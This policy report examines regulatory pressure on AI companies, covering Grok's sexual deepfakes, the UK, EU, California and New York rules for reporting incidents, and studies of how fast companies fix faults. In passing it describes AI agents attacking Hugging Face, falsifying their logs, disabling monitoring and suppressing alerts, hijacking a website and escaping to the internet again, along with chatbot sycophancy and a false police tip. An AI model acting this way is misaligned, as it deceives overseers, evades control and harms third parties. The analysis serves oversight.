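The problem persisted in June. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a Wired investigation found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. People were also openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions. It is therefore unclear how long a lasting fix would take.

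### Gaps in the law and slow investigations

X's statement of 14 January covered Grok's account and the version of Grok inside X, but did not mention the separate Grok website and app. British law has a similar gap. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone service, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search. X may have limited its restrictions for other reasons, such as that the pictures causing the outcry were on X. But a company has little reason to change the other versions of a product when the regulator can act on only one.

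Ofcom's case against X was still open in its update of 14 October, nine months after it began, and the regulator had not issued a provisional finding. Its investigations normally take months because it has to gather evidence and give the company a full chance to respond. These steps make a decision more likely to survive a court challenge, but they are little help to someone whose picture is circulating now.

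X fixed one problem immediately after Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The regulator had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, in specific circumstances unrelated to the Grok reports.

The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, more than ten months after it opened. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches of the same law, so X had reason to take the investigation seriously. But Vergnolle notes that the US administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the law less strictly. If X expects that pressure to succeed, a fine is less of a threat.

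### What made a demand effective

| Demand | How specific | Deadline | Pressure behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: set up direct police contacts | One defined step | Ministers expected action within days | Threat of legislation | OpenAI promised it two days after the meeting |
| Canada: recheck a year of flagged messages | One defined task | None announced | Threat of legislation | Under way, according to Solomon; OpenAI did not confirm it |
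| Ofcom: explain what X was doing about Grok | A set of questions | Four days | Possible investigation and fines | X replied on time |
| Ofcom: fix the gap in age checks | One defined fault | None announced | Investigation already open | X fixed it immediately |
| European Commission: assess and reduce Grok's risks | Broad | None announced | Possible fines | No decision by early December |

The companies responded fastest when a government named one thing to fix. A specific demand makes it harder to dispute whether a company has complied. But governments may also find it easiest to be specific about small problems. Repairing an age check is much simpler than making an image generator safe, so X's quick response doesn't show that it would have obeyed an equally precise demand about Grok.

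A narrow demand, such as one for faster content reviews, can also miss its purpose because a company can meet it without making better decisions. X met targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of hateful and terrorist posts more quickly, according to the company's own figures in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom was still worried about how X handled such material.

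Deadlines work best when they apply to the change itself. X replied by Ofcom's deadline of 9 January, but the restrictions came only after two countries had blocked Grok. In Canada, ministers asked for concrete actions within days and received a letter of promises, most of them undated. Solomon could have asked OpenAI to finish rechecking old cases by the end of April and report the number it referred to the police.

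A penalty has more effect if the government can impose it soon. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok within a weekend. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but only after a long investigation. Canada had no specific penalty for a company that failed to refer a dangerous user, and the law Fraser threatened would have had to pass Parliament first. OpenAI still responded quickly, perhaps because the shooting had badly damaged its reputation and it hoped to influence any new law.

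Fast penalties have drawbacks too. Blocking a whole service cuts off people who use it harmlessly, and a government could use the same power to block a chatbot whose political answers it dislikes. Ofcom says a British court can order a block only in the most serious cases, partly because of the effect on freedom of expression.

Governments also need to test a change before they relax the pressure. Malaysia and the Philippines gave up their strongest leverage based on an announcement. A few dozen prompts like those Reuters used would have shown them within a day that Grok was still making sexualised pictures of people who had not consented.

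On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to enforce a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that companies had a fixed deadline of that day to adapt, and that the ban also covers general chatbots without adequate safeguards. The ban is a more specific demand than the Commission's investigation. The national authorities that enforce it will still have to decide which safeguards are adequate, which is difficult because users can sometimes get around OpenAI's and Google's filters too.

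## How quickly must a company report a serious incident?

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to officials. As of December 2026, California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Those that follow the European Union's code of practice have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident there. From January 2027, New York will allow only 72 hours. But these laws define incidents so narrowly that, according to California officials, OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

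### The four sets of deadlines

The deadlines come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, and New York's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* summarises Article 73.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: code of practice | EU: AI Act, Article 73 | New York: RAISE Act |
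|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Yes, for companies that signed it | In practice, from 2 December 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Covers | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose models that pose systemic risk | High-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions | The same models as California |
| Trigger | Discovering a critical safety incident | Learning, or reasonably suspecting, that the model was involved in a serious incident | Becoming aware of a serious incident | Concluding, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred |
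| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 2 days for such a disruption or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
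| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an authority suited to the danger, such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | National authorities | Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases, as in California |
| Publicity | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summaries from January 2027 | No duty to publish the report | No duty to publish the report | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summaries from January 2028 |
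| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, for breaching the underlying law | Set by each member state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. But the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", though it doesn't specify a number of days. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

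Article 73 covers a different group of products, high-risk systems, and was due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed the sections of the Act that classify and regulate these systems (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's main list of sensitive uses. Until the classification rules take effect, no system legally counts as high-risk, so companies have nothing to report under Article 73, even though one could argue that the article already applies because it is in another part of the Act.

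The two state laws let the attorney general seek penalties only from large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but neither law penalises them for failing to do so.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also limits who is covered. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have trained a model that large in January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as a large developer. A company that trains an equally dangerous model with less computing power doesn't have to report incidents involving it.

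### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe

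Under the first definition, a company wouldn't have to report that a foreign government had stolen its best model, as long as nobody was hurt. The same law's whistleblower rules use a slightly broader definition, which also counts damage to property. An employee may therefore have legal protection for raising an incident that the company doesn't have to report.

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the Hugging Face attack with these definitions, which Illinois also uses in a law of its own. The attack injured nobody, so only the fourth could apply, and all of its conditions have to be met:

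| Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls | Unclear in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | Arguably yes, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not their honesty |
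| It demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe | The hardest to show, because the damage was far below 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion |

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, METR and Redwood Research published evidence that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This is some of the most relevant evidence, and it makes the first condition much easier to meet. Whether the attack met the third condition is still doubtful.

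In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This behaviour comes closer to the fourth definition. The agents were not in a test designed to make them deceive anyone. OpenAI may have reported the episodes to the state, but the public cannot tell because such reports are confidential.

Arnold and Llerena object that the definition depends on facts a company often can't establish until someone has investigated, such as whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has increased. One purpose of a report is to start that investigation. They would require a brief notice of any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or exposes a failure of security. A fuller account could follow once the company has dealt with the problem.

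The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make companies report every security breach. That limit is sensible, because officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may overlook a serious one, but it is a weak defence of a definition that excludes an attack by hundreds of agents on another company. Even OpenAI, which opposed California's earlier bill SB 1047, asked the state in August to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

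### One incident under three sets of rules

The reporting period also starts at different moments under the three regimes. A hypothetical incident in February 2027, when New York's law will be in force, shows how much this matters. The developer is a large Californian company that sells a model in New York and Europe, has signed the European code, and also uses the model internally as a coding agent.

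| Date | What the company learns | Report due in California | Report due in New York | Report due in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The agent switched off its monitoring and falsified its logs | 16 February, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe | 4 February, on the same condition | Probably none, because nobody has been harmed |
| 3 February | The agent had also broken into a clinic in Lyon and copied patients' records | No new duty | No new duty | 8 February |
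| 10 February | A patient died because the attack left doctors unable to open the records | 25 February | 13 February | 20 February |

If the attack was still endangering other patients on 10 February, the company would have until the next day to warn an authority able to help them.

New York would receive the report of the death up to 12 days before California. The gap could be wider if the cause of death was uncertain. New York requires only a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the European code requires only a reasonable suspicion. In California, the company must have "discovered" the incident, and its lawyers could argue that this happened only when its investigation was complete.

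The reports would also differ in content. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the model was in internal use. The European code requires the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, and what the company has done in response. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code treats an incident as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures. It doesn't require a test of whether they work, so a company could file its final report before it has a lasting fix.

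On its own, the discovery of 1 February might not have to be reported under any of the rules. The company judges whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. If it decides the risk hasn't increased, it files nothing, and officials have no report to question. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic took months to find and disclose, probably wouldn't have to be reported either.

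Most harm to individual chatbot users in the United States would probably go unreported. Suppose a model encourages a user's delusions until she needs hospital treatment. In Lyon, this could count as serious harm to a person's health, which the company must report within 15 days under the EU code. In Ohio, the company would probably not report it, because a chatbot that flatters its users is not out of its developer's control. SB 53's 24-hour rule also would not have required OpenAI to call the police about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, since it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

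### Companion chatbots in California

A separate California law, SB 243, has covered some of these harms for companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

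SB 243 sets no deadline for reporting an individual case. From July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their procedures and on how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The report doesn't have to include deaths. A referral made in February 2027 would first appear in the report due in July 2028, about 17 months later. The office will publish the data, but a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress.

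Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, whereas only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

### How a company meets a deadline

A company can't report an incident that its staff haven't recognised, so it has to build the legal duty into its ordinary response to problems. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan that works in roughly this order:

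1. Staff detect a possible incident, decide whether it qualifies under the plan, rate its severity and notify the right teams.
2. Response teams contain it and establish its root cause, scope and impact.
3. The company works on longer-term solutions.
4. Staff check whether any law requires a report, gather the relevant information from the earlier steps and send it to the authorities.

The plan deliberately defines incidents more broadly than the law does, so engineers can respond to a misbehaving agent without first asking a lawyer how to classify it. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for the reports in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for them in the EU.

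OpenAI describes the legal check as part of its response but doesn't say how soon it begins. If the company waited until engineers had found the root cause, it might meet a 15-day deadline but would probably miss a 72-hour one. It would be safer to involve a lawyer during triage and record the hour when staff first suspected an incident. The company could then send an incomplete report on time. California and New York accept amended reports, and under the European code, companies should note what they don't yet know.

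Quick repairs may also conflict with the duty to preserve evidence. Once Article 73 applies, a company investigating a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Engineers who want to retrain a faulty model immediately would have to send a notice first.

Staff may also hesitate to report an incident for fear that the report will be used against the company in court. The European Commission says that reporting an incident does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That offers some reassurance about how the Commission will treat a report, but it doesn't stop an injured person from suing.

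A reporting deadline only works if staff recognise that an incident has occurred. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and let the test continue. Even a 24-hour deadline would have made no difference that day, because nobody thought there was an incident to report.

### What OpenAI reports voluntarily

Voluntary reports have told the public more than the mandatory ones. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 16 September 2026, it promised to publish regular reports on misalignment, meaning cases in which its models behave in unexpected, concerning or unauthorised ways. It described six such cases that day, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The promise followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had written to public websites. In one case in May, agents hijacked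 a German website, and OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking before Reuters reported it.

Anyone can read these reports, whereas a report under SB 53 goes to a few officials. The public reports can also cover events that harmed nobody, which may be the most useful events to learn from in preventing worse ones. Other developers can check whether their own agents behave the same way.

The weakness is that OpenAI chooses what to include and when. If the figures in California's lawsuit are right, the public had heard of only about a third of the loss-of-control incidents the company had admitted to.

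OpenAI also limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although an OpenAI team had noticed trouble in May. They agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated and repaired the failure. Their report therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence of whether OpenAI responded well. A regulator that could demand records would not have to accept such terms.

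### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

No US federal law sets a deadline for reporting AI incidents. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that New York and California would both let companies follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state one, but that no such federal standard existed when the RAISE Act was signed in March 2026.

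The closest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. The White House announced its deadlines on 3 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

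These dates concern how companies organise their safety work and don't set a deadline for reporting an incident. The auditors could still improve reporting if the companies let them compare internal incident logs with the reports sent to officials, which would directly show whether a company classifies awkward events as minor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

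| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others |

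Evaluators inside a company could learn of an incident on the day it happened, so the length of a reporting deadline would matter less. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the Act immediately.

### Penalties so far

No company is known to have paid a penalty for reporting an AI incident late under any of these laws. New York's law and Article 73 don't yet apply in practice, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. California has been able to enforce its law for nearly a year, and its attorney general can obtain a penalty only by suing, so a case would normally be public.

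The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. The California Attorney General does not list SB 53 among the legal grounds on the complaint's first page, which fits the state's view that the attack was not reportable. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in another way when it released a new coding model. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

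The absence of penalties is weak evidence that companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, should at least show whether the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed any incidents. It won't show whether a report was late unless it includes the date when the company's staff discovered the problem, and officials will usually have to rely on the company for that date.

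## Does outside pressure make companies respond faster?

Companies that come under outside pressure usually change something within weeks, and often within days. It is much harder to show that the pressure caused the change, or that the change solved the problem. The clearest evidence that publicity speeds up repairs comes from older research on face recognition and software security.

### Eight cases compared

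The table lists eight cases in the order of their triggers. "Unknown" means that the necessary dates are not public, and "not established" means that no public test has shown that the repair works.

| Case | Trigger | Time before pressure | Time to first measure | Time to lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Vox report, 17 May 2024 | About 1 month | 5 days | Not established |
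| Character.AI and minors | Garcia lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Unknown | 51 days | None by December 2025 |
| Sycophancy in ChatGPT | Users' complaints, 25 April 2025 | 25–55 days | 2 days | At least 104 days |
| Meta's rules for chatbots | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 | About 17 months | Before publication | Not established |
| ChatGPT and suicidal teenagers | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | 57–86 days | 34 days | Not established |
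| Sexualised images from Grok | Ofcom's questions, 5 January 2026 | Unknown | At most 9 days | None by June 2026 |
| OpenAI's police referrals | Press report, 20 February 2026 | 235–264 days | Unknown | Not established |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July 2026 | About 51 days | 3 days | Not established |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. The Raine figure runs from an internal presentation in June 2025 on protecting vulnerable users, but an OpenAI researcher had seen the general danger in 2020. The Meta figure runs from an employee's note about parental controls, which concerned a related danger rather than the exact rules that Reuters exposed. The exit agreements discouraged former staff from describing dangers, but were not themselves a dangerous product.

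Five of the seven first measures with known dates came within about two weeks of the outside pressure, if Meta's response is timed from Reuters' questions. The two slower ones, ChatGPT's parental controls and Character.AI's separate model for minors, followed lawsuits. They also required new software, so the difference doesn't show that journalists get faster results than lawyers. The quick measures mostly used or changed something the company already had. OpenAI restored an older model, Meta deleted some passages and X restricted an existing feature.

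Lasting fixes are much rarer. Only the sycophancy case has a figure, and GPT-5 only partly solved that problem. Testers could still get around Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors more than 13 months after the lawsuit. Grok's website was still hosting sexual deepfakes about five months after Ofcom's questions.

In all five cases with both figures, the company had known about the risk for longer than it took to make its first change once pressure began. At first sight, this suggests that the companies could have acted much sooner and that pressure made them act.

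### Why the table can't show cause

The public mostly hears about risks that companies were slow to fix, because outsiders have more time to find them. Suppose a company records 100 risks, fixes 90 of them in ten days each and leaves the other ten open for 300 days. If a journalist or lawyer has a 0.2% chance of finding each open risk on any given day, outsiders would find, on average, about two of the 90 risks that were fixed quickly and four or five of the ten that were left open.

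| | Fixed in 10 days | Left open for 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 90 | 10 |
| Chance that outsiders find each one | 2% | 45% |
| Expected number found | 1.8 | 4.5 |

The company responds slowly to only 10% of the risks, but these make up about 70% of the cases that become public. Anyone who judged the company by its public cases would think it far more negligent than it is. Lists of cases where pressure worked have the same weakness. Allmendinger and colleagues point to Snap's new safeguards for its chatbot and two other fixes that followed pressure, but nobody has a comparable list of fixes that companies made quietly.

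The long waits in the table therefore partly reflect how cases come to light. The short waits after the trigger are harder to explain this way. If outsiders found slow cases at random moments and their pressure changed nothing, the wait after the trigger would on average be about as long as the wait before it. It was shorter in all five cases, which would happen by chance about one time in 32. This suggests that pressure speeds up the first response, but five prominent cases are a small and unrepresentative sample.

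The timing of outside pressure also isn't random. Grok's users made so many sexualised pictures in early January that X might have restricted the feature that month even if Ofcom had said nothing.

Companies had begun some fixes before the outside pressure and made others for different reasons. OpenAI was already working on protecting vulnerable users, and it stopped its hacking tests because of an internal alert. If we count the days from when the pressure began, we wrongly credit outsiders for all this work.

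The table could also understate the effect of pressure. A developer that sees a rival taken to court may fix the same fault in its own chatbot before anyone complains. That fix looks voluntary, and the table omits it because no trigger came before it. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model, which came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, pose a similar problem.

### What 1,060 incidents show

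A larger sample reduces the influence of a few famous cases. *What Comes After Harm* covers 1,060 entries from AIAAIC, a public archive of AI incidents, all submitted before December 2024. Researchers read the entries and picked out 671 in which somebody did more than make a statement. They developed categories of response from 200 of these, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to apply the categories to the whole set.

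| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Fine, ban, dismissal or other penalty | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 11% |
| Change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| End of a product or feature | 4% |

The study reports "remedy" in 15% of incidents, but that category covers only penalties and compensation. The study counts repairs, removals, discontinued products and new policies as "reform", which occurred in 28% of incidents. The 15% figure is therefore not the share of incidents in which companies did something useful.

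AI companies made statements in 489 incidents but changed a system's design in only 109. Some incidents with no recorded design change may not have needed one, and in others companies may have repaired the system without telling anyone.

The model's labels for actions matched human labels 87% of the time in a check of 200 incidents. With an error rate that high, the figure for a rare response, such as the 4% for discontinued products, could easily be off by a large fraction of its true value.

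Cases started by regulators were far more likely to have concrete consequences than cases started by private parties, which fits the idea that the power to punish matters. But regulators can choose cases they expect to win, and many private lawsuits had not finished when the study ended. The study also doesn't measure how long each response took, so it can't show whether pressure made any company respond faster.

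### Denial in a larger set of news reports

Popchanovska and colleagues started with 9,705 entries from three incident databases. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to look for responses in one news article per entry, and it found none in 2,803 of them. It sorted the responses in 6,893 of the remaining entries, giving each entry up to five labels from a list of 32. The responses could come from anyone, including courts and regulators, so 6,893 is not the number of company responses.

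Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of the sorted entries mentioned a restriction on an AI system or its use. Only 3.3% to 4.4% mentioned denial and avoidance, a category that covers companies that publicly reject responsibility, refuse to act, conceal a harm they know about, or delay dealing with it.

The low figure for denial doesn't contradict the 51% for statements in the smaller study, because most statements aren't denials. Apologies and promises to improve count as statements too. The model also received only the category names, without definitions, so it may have missed less obvious denials.

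The labels seem fairly reliable otherwise. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and their labels overlapped by 66%. The model's labels overlapped more with each person's, by 76% and 81%.

### Deny, diminish or rebuild

Popchanovska and colleagues draw on situational crisis communication theory, which the communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed to explain how organisations respond publicly to a crisis. In this theory, the right response depends on how responsible people think the organisation is. Coombs groups the main responses into three strategies. The examples below come from the cases in the table.

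| Strategy | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Rejects the claim, attacks the accuser or blames somebody else | xAI answered Reuters' questions about Grok with "Legacy Media Lies" |
| Diminish | Offers excuses or plays down the harm | OpenAI's spokesperson said every major laboratory had identified the problem behind California's lawsuit |
| Rebuild | Apologises or compensates people | Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge |

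People blame a company more for a crisis it could have prevented than for an accident. Evidence that staff knew about the danger can show that an apparent accident was preventable, which makes denial less convincing and gives the company a stronger reason to apologise. This may be why leaked documents, such as OpenAI's exit papers, are so effective.

The theory is about reputation, so it predicts what a company will say better than it predicts what its engineers will do. Altman's apology did not change how OpenAI refers users to the police. A company can also deny a claim and still fix the fault, perhaps because its lawyers worry that an apology would help a plaintiff, so the number of denials doesn't show how many companies failed to act.

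### What news reports leave out

Both incident studies rely heavily on journalism, so they overstate how common lawsuits are, undercount fixes that companies don't publicise, and can count promises as completed changes. Avoidance is probably more common than the reported 3.3% to 4.4%, because journalists usually don't write about a company that ignores a complaint.

Popchanovska and colleagues also used only the first article linked to each incident, so their data can miss repairs made after that article was published. Their entries on Adam Raine's death include the lawsuit and OpenAI's promises, but not the parental controls that followed. A follow-up search six months after each incident would show how many promises companies had kept.

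### Face recognition firms before and after an audit

The 2018 Gender Shades audit comes closer to a controlled comparison. It tested how well commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could identify gender from photographs of members of parliament with lighter and darker skin. All three products made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

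The researchers privately sent the companies their results on 19 December 2017, without naming any company in the paper. The results and names became public in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test that August and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

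| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4 points |

The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so fairness improved without a loss of overall accuracy. After the private notice, IBM took 66 days to release its new version, Microsoft took 189 and Megvii took 190. Counting from the press coverage on 9 February, IBM took only 14 days, but that figure is misleading because it had almost certainly begun work earlier.

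This is better evidence than the table of AI cases because the researchers gave every product the same test, and tested the named companies' products both before and after publication. But they had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so it's unclear how much those two had improved. They also didn't choose the companies at random. They added Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit, and Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police. The large gaps that remained at both companies suggest that naming mattered, but they don't give a precise estimate of its effect.

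The repairs were also narrow. NIST, the US standards institute, later tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

The lesson applies best to chatbot faults that outsiders can test with a fixed set of prompts. Reuters tested Grok in a similar way in two rounds. The lesson is less useful for harms that develop over weeks of conversation. Outsiders usually can't test unreleased agents.

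Commercial incentives differ too. A more accurate face classifier is a better product, so the named companies gained from fixing theirs. A chatbot that turns away minors or stops flattering people may lose users. Publicity may have less effect when a company has to give something up, so the 17.7 to 30.4 points probably overstate what naming a chatbot developer would achieve.

### Software flaws before and after disclosure

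In a larger comparison from software security, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how quickly companies released patches, the updates that repair security flaws. They used records from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and the website SecurityFocus. When a flaw was publicly disclosed, the chance that a company would release a patch at any given moment, if it hadn't already, rose nearly two and a half times because of the disclosure.

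The instantaneous probability, or hazard, is the chance that a company releases a patch at a given moment if it has not yet done so. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of patching a flaw on each day while it is secret, and a 2.5% chance on each day after disclosure. Half of the secret flaws would get a patch within about 69 days, and half of the disclosed ones within about 28 days. These daily rates are invented to illustrate how large the effect can be.

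This method can include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which a simple average of repair times would leave out. It would also suit the table of AI cases, where most lasting fixes have no end date. Arora and colleagues also found that companies responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws disclosed by CERT. Companies may give more attention to a trusted source, although CERT may also receive different kinds of flaw.

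Disclosure was also not random. A researcher might publish a flaw sooner if it is easy to understand, and such a flaw may also be easy to repair. The estimate of two and a half times could therefore partly reflect repairs that would have been quick anyway.

Later research suggests that more disclosure isn't always better. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 473 flaws. When somebody published working attack code before a patch was available, criminals gained a head start and companies didn't act with more urgency. This doesn't directly contradict Arora and colleagues, because the analysis covered only flaws that attackers had exploited, and it may concern customers who install patches as well as the companies that write them.

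The software result is most relevant to AI when publicity makes a fault more dangerous. If somebody publishes a method for making a chatbot help with a cyberattack, more people can use the method immediately, so the developer has a security reason to respond quickly. A newspaper report that a chatbot encourages delusions does not help attackers, and the developer's only reason to hurry may be the damage to its reputation.

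A company can patch the flaw an agent used to escape much as it would any other software flaw, but the agent's tendency to look for another one is harder to fix. OpenAI's agents found a different route to the internet within days of a repair in July 2026.

### Promises without enforcement

Governments often ask for voluntary commitments because companies can agree to them faster than a legislature can pass a law. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight such commitments to the White House, which included testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their risks. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments had no penalties for breaking them and no system for checking compliance.

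*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled any disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

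The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

A missing point does not prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scores can also be too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got credit for labelling such content, and the researchers awarded points for good steps even if a company did something that contradicted them elsewhere.

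The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no similar companies that refused to sign. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's existing practices suited the commitments better, which could mean that companies are most willing to promise what they already do.

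The study is stronger evidence that vague promises are hard to check. Before discussing their disagreements, the two researchers gave the same score in only 76% of cases, partly because the wording was ambiguous. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state a specific goal, suit each company's role and include public proof of compliance. Some promises in the White House accord of September 2026, such as hiring an outside auditor by 31 December, are easier to verify.

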